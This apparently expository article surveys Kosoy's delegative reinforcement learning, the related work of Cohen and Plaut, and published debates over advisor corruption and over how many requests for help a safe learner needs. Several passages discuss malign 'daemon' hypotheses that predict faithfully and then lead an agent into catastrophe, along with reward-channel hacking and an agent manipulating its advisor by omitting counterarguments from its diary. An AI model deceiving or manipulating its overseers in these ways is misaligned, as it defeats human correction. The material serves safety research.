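Kosoy replaced the definition on 30 November 2017, in *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*. Instead of the real loss, the new soft maximiser formula uses a number L, from 0 to infinity, that measures how strongly the advisor avoids an action. An action is exactly e^(−β · L) times as likely as the advisor's most likely action, and the advisor never takes an action with infinite L.

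In the uncorrupted case, L is at least as large as the utility that the action gives up. The new definition requires only that, for any policy the agent follows, the expected discounted sum of L is at least the expected discounted sum of the real losses, apart from an error that vanishes as the horizon grows. An advisor may therefore underrate losses at some times if they overrate them enough at others.

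Complete corruption is then a special case. If the action that leads to corruption has infinite L, the sum is infinite and the condition holds whatever the advisor does afterwards. For partial corruption, a finite aversion to the action is enough. Suppose the advisor underrates every loss by 0.00001 after some action, and the horizon is 1,000 rounds. If this starts early, the errors add up to about 0.01, so the advisor must have overrated the losses beforehand by 0.01 in total. With β = 100, an extra loss of 0.01 on one action makes the advisor about a third as likely to take it. If the advisor instead underrates every later loss by 0.01, the total is about 10, which is ten times the largest possible actual loss.

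The agent changes too, and now decides whether to act or ask using its estimate of L instead of the real loss, so it adopts the advisor's aversion to corruption. The rest of the proof stays nearly the same, and β must still grow faster than t^(2/3). The average regret over N hypotheses is at most a term of order t^(2/3)/β, plus (N−1)/t^(1/3), plus the error allowed in the new condition. The middle term, which accounts for the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis, is 0.09 with ten hypotheses and a horizon of a million rounds.

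This result is for DIRL, which makes a much stronger assumption about the advisor. For an advisor assumed only to be sane, Kosoy has just two versions. In one, a state is either corrupt or not. In the other, from *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, corruption can occur with a small probability in dangerous states. Neither covers an advisor whose judgment drifts a little every day.

### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

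The agent's own hypotheses can also be dangerous. A learning system that searches a huge space of programs for good predictors may find one that contains an intelligent agent with its own aims. Such a program can predict correctly for years and then make a false prediction that leads to an irreversible catastrophe if the system believes it, so a good track record is no protection. Kosoy calls these programs malign hypotheses, or "daemons". Others call the agents inside them mesa-optimisers.

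Suppose the agent has two equally likely hypotheses about the original three-button machine, and both have been right for a thousand rounds. The true hypothesis now implies that button *c* breaks the machine, while the malign one implies that *c* doubles the reward. An ordinary posterior sampler has an even chance of drawing the malign hypothesis and pressing *c*.

A DRL agent would delegate, because under the true hypothesis the advisor never presses *c*. The malign hypothesis has to include a sane advisor, who would press a button this useful with probability above ε. Each time the real advisor does not press it, the malign hypothesis becomes less likely. If the two hypotheses otherwise predict the advisor's choices in the same proportions and ε is 0.1, the odds of the malign hypothesis fall by at least a tenth with each delegation and are below 1 in 100 after 44.

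Kosoy's regret bound does not depend on why a hypothesis is wrong, so it covers malign hypotheses as well as innocent mistakes, as long as the list of hypotheses is finite, includes the truth, and pairs every world with a sane advisor. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar claim about hostile reasoners that try to influence the agent through its initial beliefs. The agent approaches the optimum whatever those beliefs are, but they affect how quickly it gets there. Kosoy left it to future work to limit the damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the agent's initial beliefs.

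### The same defence for an imitator

In February 2021, Michael Cohen proposed the same defence for a system that only imitates. His post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presents a learner that watches a human demonstrator and asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator assign different probabilities to an action. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. For example, suppose the only actions are "left" and "right", and one model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 while another gives it 0.4. The learner then goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3. Cohen and his co-authors prove that events the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause remain unlikely under the imitator.

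Kosoy commented that this was "exactly the method" of her delegative learning papers. She described DIRL as, in effect, imitation that also removes the noise from the advisor's behaviour.

Cohen then asked about a trap that the advisor enters with a probability of one in a billion. He understood Kosoy's algorithm to place no limit on the agent's own chance of entering it. Kosoy confirmed this, since her theorem rules out such an advisor. She thought it would be straightforward to allow unsafe actions with a small probability δ, provided δ is much smaller than ε, but she had not worked out the details.

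Cohen cared most about the ratio between the agent's and the advisor's chances of doing something unsafe when the programmers don't know the advisor's chance in advance. Kosoy could offer only a loose relationship, and only for DIRL, where the advisor's chance per round is at most about e^(−β) and the agent's chance over the whole horizon is at most about t^(2/3)/β. With a horizon of a million rounds and β = 100,000, the agent's limit is 0.1 and the advisor's limit over the same period is below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰, so the bounds allow the agent's risk to be vastly larger than the advisor's.

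The designer also has to know ε, δ or β to get the best bound. Kosoy suggested that a designer who doesn't know them can assume values that become more lenient as the horizon grows. The assumption then becomes true at some unknown horizon and the regret still vanishes, but the designer can't calculate a bound on the regret for any particular horizon. Cohen's learner has one parameter, which depends on a guess about the initial probability of the true model and not on how often the demonstrator enters each trap. Kosoy attributed the difference to their goals. Cohen wants a good imitation, while she wants the agent to perform nearly optimally even though its advisor doesn't, which requires stronger assumptions.

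### How many requests the defence takes

Paul Christiano objected to the number of requests that *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* could require. Suppose a learner has N hypotheses, of which one is true, and faces N decisions, each of which could be catastrophic. For one decision, every false hypothesis implies that the same catastrophic action is right. For each of the others, a single false hypothesis implies that the right action is catastrophic, and the rest agree with the true hypothesis. At every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with the other N−1, and the learner can't tell whether that one is true, so it has to ask every time.

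The number of requests then grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the true hypothesis. Christiano thought that p could be smaller than 2^(−10¹⁴). DRL has the same weakness, since one surviving hypothesis is enough to block an action. Its limit on delegations also grows at least in proportion to N, because η must be below 1/N.

Cohen accepted the calculation and said the bound he had proved was even worse. But he found the scenario preposterous as a description of the real world, where most wrong hypotheses make ordinary errors early on. If each observation eliminates at least half of them, the number of requests grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. After that, the number depends on how likely the true hypothesis is compared with the treacherous ones.

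Kosoy sketched an algorithm based on this for the simplest case, with two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses. The designer assumes that the true hypothesis has an initial probability of at least p and that all the malign hypotheses together have at most m. For each action, the learner adds up the initial probabilities of the surviving hypotheses that support it. If one total exceeds the other by more than m, or if the other is zero, the learner takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise it asks the advisor.

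As long as the surviving hypotheses total much more than m, each request eliminates about half of that total. After that, only about m/p hypotheses can remain, and each request eliminates at least one. The learner therefore needs on the order of log(1/m) + m/p requests. With m = 0.01 and p = 0.0001, this is a little over 100, compared with the roughly 10,000 that Christiano's argument would suggest.

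The sketch assumes that a learner without malign hypotheses would be safe, which Kosoy found plausible but wanted to justify formally. It also assumes that asking never makes a situation worse, which she said people should question. Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of requests for deterministic humans, and expected something like (m/p)² for people whose choices are partly random. He still thought m/p might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Practical algorithms also tend to run one hypothesis at a time, so comparing m/p of them could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by m/p. And if many aligned systems stopped to ask at the same moment, waiting might be dangerous.

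Kosoy at first replied that m/p could be that large only if the agent was inside a simulation run by someone hostile, in which case AI risk would be a minor concern by comparison. She later withdrew this. A complete hypothesis has to specify both the laws of the world and where in that world the agent's observations come from. A hypothesis about hostile simulators specifies the second part briefly, because simulators would choose exactly the moments when an attack would benefit them. A false hypothesis of this kind can therefore be simpler than the true one.

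Kosoy then suggested initial beliefs that give more weight to simple laws but don't give less weight to a complicated account of where the observations come from, as long as that account is easy to compute. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any gap in such a scheme. Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless, because they would raise the probability of the true hypothesis about as much as that of the malign ones. Neither had a proof. The value of the defence depends on who is right, because the number of requests is practical if m/p is 100 but not if it is 2¹⁰⁰.

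### Accident or intention?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Kosoy's research agenda in his newsletter in 2019, doubted that traps deserved so much attention. He thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried much more about a system that works against people and causes one on purpose.

Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes can also be seen as the result of ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward channel acts on purpose, but it does so because it doesn't know which states are corrupt. A malign hypothesis may contain an agent that knows what it is doing, but the agent relying on that hypothesis doesn't know. Delegation supplies the missing knowledge in both cases. The main exception she allowed was a hostile program that affects the world other than through the agent's predictions.

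Shah struggled to connect this to the mathematics, since a DRL agent maximises a fixed reward function and can't learn that it should pursue another. He also didn't think it was much progress if the agent is safe only because it never enters states where reward hacking could occur. Kosoy explained how the proof replaces corrupt states with a dead end, and asked whether an agent should explore a state in which someone has scrambled a human's brain to make the human give high rewards. Shah agreed that it shouldn't.

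Kosoy's claim about corrupt states rests on a theorem, but her answer to another of Shah's doubts is more of an analogy. The theory draws a sharp boundary between the agent and the world, while a real agent runs on a computer that the world can damage. Shah allowed that an advisor aware of such problems might avoid them like other traps. Kosoy agreed, since destroying the agent is irreversible from the agent's point of view. The theory can represent damage to the agent's computer as a trap, but this helps the agent only if its hypotheses describe how its actions could affect its hardware and the advisor never risks such damage.

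Shah's remaining worries were about plans that nobody recognises as dangerous. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realise the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy again pointed to the advisor's diary, in which the agent would first have to explain the gadget, but she conceded that this isn't enough protection against manipulation. The agent could write down every argument the advisor might think of for its plan and leave out those against it. She hoped to strengthen the defence with ideas from "debate", an approach in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

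Shah asked whether DRL was any safer than having a human review every action, or just did the same thing with less effort. Kosoy said the current version was more or less the latter, with a rather conservative reviewer. The version she hoped to develop would limit how far the agent's behaviour could differ from the advisor's, rather than divide actions into permitted and forbidden. The agent would then do what the advisor would do on their "best day".

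Shah and Kosoy disagreed about where the hypotheses would come from. Shah saw finding the right ones as the main difficulty, and suspected that far more hypotheses lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both capable and safe. He also didn't expect real systems to have an explicit list. Kosoy argued that any system intelligent enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe must already have sophisticated models of people, so modelling the advisor adds little to the task. This is a reasonable argument that such a system could model the advisor, but it doesn't show that the system would also recognise corruption. The theorems can't settle the matter because they assume that the list of hypotheses already includes the true one.

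## Which simplifications does the theory rest on, and can they be removed?

Besides its conditions on the advisor, Kosoy's regret bound relies on several simplifications. The list of hypotheses is finite and includes the true one, and the agent starts by treating them all as equally likely. All the hypotheses share the same reward function and the same finite set of states, which the agent can observe. The advisor reacts only to the current state. The designer knows the horizon in advance, and the agent has enough computing power to plan under every hypothesis. Some of these assumptions only make the proof easier, and a better proof might not need them. Others are necessary because no agent could learn in this setting without them.

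### Finitely many states, all visible

The proof relies heavily on the set of states being finite. In a finite MDP, the best attainable utility from a state approaches a limit as γ approaches 1, and Kosoy defines safe actions by comparing such limits. Finiteness also guarantees that Blackwell optimal actions exist, and that a mistake loses either a fixed share of the long-run value or at most a fixed number of rewards, however long the horizon. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of states.

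In the 2019 paper, the agent sees the state directly. Kosoy's October 2017 version assumes less. The agent receives observations, and each hypothesis has its own rule for computing the state from the history of actions and observations. Suppose a machine jams for good if anyone presses its button four times in a row. No display shows the number of presses, but the agent can count them, so a hypothesis can include the count in the state. Hypotheses may even use different sets of states, but each possible rule adds to the list of hypotheses. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview of her research programme, Kosoy expects the number of such rules for a real agent to be something like doubly exponential.

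Some states, such as the contents of a sealed box, can't be computed from the history. A world with such states is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Kosoy believed in 2017 that the theory would extend to finite POMDPs, and to some infinite ones with additional structure, but gave no proof.

### A world in which small mistakes add up

The theory can't extend to every world, though. In November 2017, Kosoy constructed two worlds that no agent can learn to handle with the help of a merely sane advisor.

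The agent has three actions, *a*, *b* and *c* (for "commit"), and receives no reward until it takes *c*. If it first commits on round m, it can receive rewards only between rounds m and 2m. In world A, the chance of a reward on each of those rounds equals the share of the first m rounds on which the agent took *a*. In world B, it equals the share on which the agent took *b*.

In world A, the best policy is to take *a* on every round for about 0.69 times the horizon and then commit. Waiting longer to commit lengthens the rewarded period but also delays it. At a horizon of 1,000 rounds, this policy takes *a* for 693 rounds and has a utility of 0.25. The same holds for *b* in world B.

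The advisor knows which world it is in but is careless. When the best policy calls for *a* or *b*, the advisor flips a coin between the two, and when it calls for *c*, the advisor takes *c*. One wrong flip lowers the chance of a reward by 1/693 in each of 693 rounds, which loses about one reward in total. In DRL, an advisor can make mistakes of this size any number of times and still count as sane.

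Kosoy suggested a definition of sanity for general worlds that captures this. The advisor must take the best action with probability at least ε and may take any other action with probability at most e^(−β · loss), where β grows more slowly than the horizon. With a horizon of 1,000 and β = 100, the limit on the probability of a wrong flip is about 0.96, well above the 0.5 required for the coin.

For the first 693 rounds, the agent can't tell the two worlds apart even if it delegates every time, because it receives no reward and the advisor flips the same coin in both. After that, the advisor's decision to commit or wait may reveal which world the agent is in, because that decision depends on the actions taken so far. But if the agent has taken the wrong action on all 693 rounds, its best remaining plan is to switch and commit around round 1,400, for a utility of 0.094. An agent that picks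 *a* or *b* at random at the start therefore has a regret of about 0.078, nearly a third of the attainable utility. No agent can do better than this in both worlds, and a longer horizon doesn't help.

A better proof wouldn't remove this limit, because it comes from the setting. None of the early choices is a trap, so the advisor has no reason to avoid any of them, but hundreds of small losses add up to a large share of the total. The agent finds out only when it is too late to make up for them. A fixed finite MDP can't behave like this at every horizon, because its states would have to record how often the agent took *a* and *b*, and the number of possible counts grows with the horizon.

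Kosoy considered a stricter condition that would also forbid the advisor from taking actions that cause small losses in the distant future, but thought it might be too demanding. An advisor who met it would have to prefer *a* to *b* because of a single reward hundreds of rounds away, which is close to the rationality DIRL requires.

### Does every state have to stay within reach?

Michael Cohen suspected that the 2017 theorem covers only ergodic MDPs because Kosoy discards every state that the agent can't reach from the start. But this only ensures that the agent can reach every remaining state from the start, while ergodicity also requires a way back. In the two-world example, one wrong action leads from s₁ to s₂, so s₂ stays in the model although no action leads back from it.

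The definition of a safe action also shows that the theorem isn't limited to ergodic worlds. In an ergodic MDP, all states have the same long-run value, so every action is safe and requiring the advisor to take only safe actions would exclude nothing. In the two-world example, this requirement excludes *b* at s₁ in the first world, because V⁰(s₁) is 1 and Q⁰(s₁, *b*) is 0. If each world comes with an advisor who always takes the safe action there, both pairs of world and advisor meet the theorem's conditions for any ε below 1, so the agent's regret goes to zero even though an ergodicity assumption would rule this example out.

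Cohen also questioned Kosoy's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to the episodic setting. His doubt was reasonable, because such bounds also exist for a single unbroken run in worlds without traps. Kosoy's 2019 paper mentions both kinds of bound.

### An advisor with a memory

The 2019 paper assumes that the advisor's choice depends only on the current state, whereas real people remember, get tired and react to what the agent has just done. This assumption is convenient but unnecessary, since Kosoy's 2017 work let the advisor's choice depend on the entire history and reached a limit of the same form on the expected number of delegations.

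But the advisor then has to be sane after every possible history. An advisor who presses the working button with probability one in five on each request meets this condition, but one who presses it on exactly every fifth request doesn't, because the probability of pressing it is zero on the other four. The hypotheses also have to describe how the advisor's habits change. If the agent doesn't know whether the advisor gets tired after 100 requests or after 200, it needs hypotheses for both.

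### One reward function for all hypotheses

The theory assumes that every hypothesis assigns the same reward to a given state, and that hypotheses differ only in where actions lead. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the designer can make the latest reward part of the state. For example, if a slot machine displays its payout, the state in which the display shows 1 has a reward of 1 under every hypothesis. Uncertainty about which machine pays best then becomes uncertainty about transition probabilities.

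Delegative reinforcement learning requires the agent to see its rewards. The proof uses the information in them to limit the loss from following a wrong hypothesis. But people also care about things they never observe, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, derived a regret bound for an agent that doesn't perceive its reward but can estimate it at any moment by running an experiment, which may mean giving up some reward.

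If no experiment reveals the reward, an agent on its own may be unable to learn even without traps, because two worlds can look the same forever and differ only in which action is good. The agent then needs someone who knows which action is good, as in delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL).

### A horizon fixed in advance

The discard threshold η and the interval length T depend on the discount factor, so the designer has to choose the horizon before the first round. Kosoy points out that her algorithm is not an anytime algorithm, meaning one that works for every horizon without having it set in advance.

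In worlds without traps, the standard remedy is to start the agent with a short horizon and restart it with a longer one each time the horizon runs out, so that its early mistakes soon hardly matter. In worlds with traps, an early mistake can do permanent damage. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and the first phase uses η = 0.01. The agent then has a probability of up to 0.09 of discarding the true hypothesis, after which it may cause irreversible damage. If each phase is 16 times as long as the previous one, the risk halves from phase to phase, but the 0.09 from the first phase remains however long the agent runs.

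The same is true of any agent whose probability of entering a trap stays fixed as the horizon grows. An anytime DRL agent would therefore have to stop taking calculated risks and keep every hypothesis until an observation refutes it. It wouldn't necessarily ask for advice forever, because the advisor's actions can refute hypotheses. But Kosoy's proof doesn't cover such an agent, because the proof requires every surviving hypothesis to have a probability of at least η.

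The interval length is easier to deal with. In *Dimensional Regret Without Resets*, which excludes traps, Kosoy thinks that varying the length would probably give an anytime algorithm. The agent in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) draws a new model at random moments instead of at fixed intervals. In worlds with a limited number of states, its average total regret over n rounds grows like √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

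### How much does a longer list have to cost?

Apart from a logarithm, Kosoy's bound on regret grows like N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. One factor of N comes from converting the bound on average regret into a worst-case bound, because each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/N. If the initial probabilities were unequal, this step would divide the average regret by the initial probability of the true hypothesis, so the agent would have the best guarantee in the worlds its designer considered most likely. The rest of the proof would still need every initial probability to be at least η.

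The list can also be infinite, but then the theory gives no rate at which regret falls. Kosoy proved in 2017 that if the advisors under all the hypotheses are ε-sane for the same ε, an agent can learn a countably infinite list of hypotheses, meaning that its regret goes to zero under each one as the horizon grows.

The finite bound suggests how this can work. An agent with horizon n could use only the first N hypotheses on the list and include more as n grows. If the other quantities stay bounded, N^(3/2) · n^(−1/4) still goes to zero as long as N grows more slowly than n^(1/6). At a horizon of a trillion rounds, n^(1/6) is only 100. The agent has no guarantee until the horizon is long enough for it to include the true hypothesis, and the designer can't know how long that is.

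No proof could remove the dependence on N altogether. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a game in which the agent must type a password of binary digits. The right password leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per round, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. No mistake is fatal, so an advisor who types at random is sane but reveals nothing about the password. With 20 digits there are about a million hypotheses, and finding the right one takes an average of half a million attempts, or about ten million rounds. The horizon therefore has to grow at least in proportion to N. With the constant C set to 1, Kosoy's bound falls below 1 in this game only at a horizon of about 3 × 10³⁹ rounds, which leaves a lot of room for a tighter bound.

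The password also shows why entropy can't replace N on its own. A million equally likely passwords have an entropy of only about 14, so a bound needs a second quantity that is large for passwords and small for more orderly worlds. *Entropic Regret I Deterministic MDPs* includes one, but when Kosoy tried to extend the result to worlds with random transitions, she got weaker rates and put the approach on hold.

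She then turned to a different method. In *Dimensional Regret Without Resets*, she proved a bound for worlds with random transitions that falls nearly as fast as (1−γ)^(1/2). Instead of counting hypotheses, states or actions, it uses three measures of how varied the hypotheses are:

- roughly, the largest number of situations that can each still surprise an agent that has learned from all the earlier ones;
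- how quickly the number of distinguishable hypotheses grows as the agent looks at finer differences, which is zero for a finite list;
- the number of independent ways in which the outcome of a single action can differ between hypotheses.

The list can be infinite and the initial beliefs needn't be uniform. The bound is useless for a world made of many cells that all change at once, because the third measure is then exponentially large. Kosoy later found she could avoid this by replacing each round with a series of rounds in which the cells change one by one.

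But the theorem excludes traps, and more strictly than her earlier definition, because it requires all states to have the same long-run value. Suppose the agent's best option is a gamble that leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 or 0 per round forever. The gamble loses no value on average, so DRL counts it as safe, but the new theorem doesn't apply to such a world. Kosoy aimed to derive the same type of bound for DRL, where she expected the no-traps condition to become a stronger condition on the advisor. In her correction to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, she says the DRL bound can be generalised to scale with a suitable dimension, but doesn't give a proof there.

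### Planning under every hypothesis

The agent needs the best policy for every hypothesis before the first round. The time needed to find the best policy for an MDP with no special structure grows with the number of states. A hundred objects with two positions each have about 10³⁰ combined states, so even one such policy is infeasible to compute.

DRL does avoid the even harder problem of finding an ideal Bayesian agent's best policy, which requires considering every possible experiment and what the agent might learn from it. In worlds with traps, even approximating this policy is NP-hard, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that this holds even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses with few states. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Kosoy's agent plans for one hypothesis at a time and relies on the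 advisor for safety, so for worlds of a given size its planning time grows only in proportion to N.

Planning in large worlds is feasible only if the hypotheses have structure the agent can exploit. Kosoy proposes languages that describe a world as a combination of parts that don't affect each other and processes that run on different timescales. In one of these languages, the best policy can be found in time polynomial in the length of the description. She lists regret bounds for this language as still to be proved.

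A more speculative idea is to let the agent run programs as additional actions and learn from their output. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent could learn about computations by trial and error even when it can't safely experiment on the world. It could then use what it learned to plan better.

*Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* presents an algorithm that is meant to fit into large-scale agents. Earlier algorithms of its type are unsuitable for complex worlds because they count how often the agent has taken each action in each state, and the new one doesn't need these counts. Sampling doesn't reduce the computation needed for DRL's safety check, though. An agent can plan with one hypothesis drawn at random, but if it checks an action against only a few hypotheses, it may leave out the one under which the action is fatal.

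In her replies in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Kosoy treats regret bounds as a standard for algorithms to meet, whatever they do internally. She doesn't claim that real systems will work through a list of hypotheses. Q-learning keeps no such list, and she says it meets a regret bound.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Limits on computation also make it unrealistic to assume that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true one. An agent can plan only with hypotheses that are much simpler than the world. The world also contains the computer that runs the agent, and often other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, the simulation never ends.

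In DRL, omitting the true hypothesis puts safety at risk as well as performance, because passing the safety check proves that an action is safe only if the check includes the true hypothesis.

For prediction tasks, learning theorists have a well-developed alternative, which requires the learner only to do about as well as the hypothesis closest to the truth. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses similar bounds for reinforcement learning. These bounds add a term to the total regret that grows in proportion to both the horizon and the distance between the truth and the nearest hypothesis, so the agent may lose a fixed share of its reward forever.

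Kosoy's own answer is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel. A hypothesis in this theory can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions, one that contains every mixture of its members. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* quotes her example of a world that is an endless sequence of bits. The hypothesis "all odd bits are 0" is the set of all distributions under which the odd bits are certain to be 0, whatever probabilities those distributions assign to the even bits.

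The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set, as if an opponent, whom Kosoy calls Murphy, chose the worst one. Suppose the agent earns 1 for guessing a bit correctly, 0 for a wrong guess and 0.6 for passing. The odd bits are always 0, so it guesses 0 and earns 1. On even bits, a predictable guess could be wrong every time and a coin flip would earn only 0.5 on average, so the agent passes. This guarantees an average of 0.8, even if the even bits follow a pattern that no computer could reproduce.

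An agent with several such hypotheses should learn to earn nearly as much as the right one guarantees, and infra-Bayesian regret measures the shortfall. The truth now only has to lie within one of the sets, which is much easier to satisfy than an exact match with one distribution, but the guarantee is weaker. If the even bits were all 1, a better-informed agent could earn 1 on every bit, while this one may earn only 0.8.

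By 2023, infra-Bayesian theory had a consistent rule for updating these beliefs and a regret analysis for a generalised bandit problem. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the extension to full reinforcement learning as future work. Bandit problems have no states, so they have no traps. None of the infra-Bayesian results listed in the paper involves an advisor.

*My take* also suggests that infra-Bayesianism may be too hard to compute in practice. It compares the theory with methods based on prediction markets, in which each trader bets only on what it knows about. Kosoy saw no reason to think her approach was harder to compute, and said it has efficient algorithms in some simple cases. She added that the market approach covers only passive prediction, and that it isn't clear how to apply it to an agent that acts.

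Combining infra-Bayesianism with delegation would take more than replacing one kind of hypothesis with another. The assumption that the advisor is sane fits in naturally, because "the advisor never presses a fatal button" is itself a statement about part of the world. But if a hypothesis leaves open what a button does in a thousand different rooms, seeing the advisor press it in one room doesn't show that it is safe in the others. An agent that guards against the worst case would have to ask again in every room, so leaving more of the world open would mean more requests. Kosoy's limit on the number of delegations also relies on the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Sets of distributions have no single entropy of this kind, so the limit would need a new proof.

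## How do other proofs about asking for help compare?

A DRL agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of the world, and its guarantee holds only if the true one is on the list. Benjamin Plaut, Stuart Russell and their co-authors proved guarantees for an agent that has no model of the world. It learns only what its advisor would do, and asks when its situation is too unlike those it has already asked about. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter kept the models but allowed a far wider range of worlds than DRL does, so they had to accept weaker guarantees.

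### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts with an agent whose only task is to avoid catastrophe. On each round, the agent observes an input, such as a gauge reading, and either acts or asks the advisor, called a mentor in the paper. Each action's payoff is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through the entire run. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

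Regret here is the advisor's chance of getting through the run without a catastrophe minus the agent's. In the version Plaut and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, it is the difference between the logarithms of these chances. In both versions, the total regret must go to zero as the number of rounds n grows. A low average per round isn't enough, because even a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round makes a catastrophe almost certain over 100,000 rounds.

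The agent can avoid asking every time only if an answer for one input is also useful for others. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. If a(x) is the advisor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a there, then for some constant L

|μ(x, a(x)) − μ(x, a(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

So if the advisor's action is right for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption holds only if the measure of distance puts the two spots far apart. Some such assumption is necessary, because if every departure from the advisor's action were fatal, the agent would have to predict the advisor without a single mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible in general.

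But local generalization isn't enough. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action is chosen at random for each section, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times gets no answer in at least nine-tenths of the sections, and it picks the wrong action there about half the time. It therefore makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of getting through every round safely is about 1 in 77,000, while the advisor runs no risk.

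Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove that worst-case regret approaches 1 for any agent that asks for help on a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. The agent therefore has to know something about the advisor in advance.

### How complicated the advisor may be

The agent knows a class of policies that includes the advisor's, and the theorems require this class to be simple by one of two standard measures, the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension. With two actions, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible combination of actions. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs can force even the best learner to make when some policy in the class is always right.

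For example, suppose the input is a pressure between 0 and 1, and the advisor opens a valve whenever it exceeds some threshold. At a single reading, the valve can be open or shut, depending on the threshold. But no threshold opens the valve at the lower of two readings and leaves it shut at the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can keep choosing a reading in the middle of the range where the threshold could still be and declare the learner wrong each time.

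A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for the theorems. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are σ-smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. Smoothness prevents the opponent from placing every reading exactly where the learner is uncertain. In the example with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which has no upper limit as n grows.

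Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, present a concrete algorithm for the smooth case with two actions. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. On each round:

1. It draws a proposed action, using the combined weight of the policies that favour each action as its probability.
2. It finds the nearest stored input for which the advisor took that same action. If this is further away than a distance r, the agent asks, does what the advisor says and stores the answer.
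3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
4. On a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it also asks what the advisor would do and reduces the weight of every policy that gave a different answer.

If the valve's threshold is 0.6 and the agent proposes to leave it shut at a reading of 0.9, the agent asks, because every reading at which the advisor left it shut is at least 0.3 away. At 0.60005, the agent may wrongly leave the valve shut because the advisor once did so at 0.59998. By the assumption, this mistake adds at most 0.00007 · L to the risk. The check in step 2 limits the risk each mistake adds, and the random questions in step 4 make mistakes rare.

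The total risk is the number of mistakes times the risk of each. If m numbers describe an input, the best balance is to make about n^((2m+1)/(2m+2)) random checks and set r to n^(−1/(m+1)). For a class of dimension d, the additional risk compared with the advisor is then at most of the order of

L · n^(−1/(2m+2)) · (d · log n + 1/σ)

With one dimension and a hundred million rounds, this means a million random checks and r = 0.0001. Leaving out constants and the last factor, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of 0.01. Questions about unfamiliar inputs add only about 10,000 requests per action. In one dimension, the 2024 version's risk falls faster, like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/4), but it asks for help more often, about n^(5/6) times instead of n^(3/4).

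The rates become very slow as the number of dimensions grows, because the agent has to cover the whole input space with questions. With ten dimensions, the share of requests takes 10⁴⁴ rounds to fall to 1 per cent. The algorithm also takes a lot of computation. For a class of VC dimension 10 and a million rounds, the known upper bound on the size of the approximating set is about 10⁷⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that it relies on measuring distances perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation.

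Like Kosoy, they have to choose the settings for a horizon known in advance. They suggest that the standard remedy, restarting with ever longer horizons, removes this requirement. But restarting loses the guarantee that the total risk goes to zero because, as in DRL, it doesn't undo the risk taken in earlier phases.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets can keep both its regret and its number of requests for help sublinear. The 2025 paper shows that it can, using the same algorithm.

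Regret is now the total reward an advisor would earn by acting alone from the start, minus the agent's total reward. If the advisor would have reached a good state that the agent can no longer reach, the agent loses reward on every later round. Local generalization now applies to the transitions, and requires that using the advisor's action from a nearby state change the probability of any set of next states by at most L times the distance between the two states.

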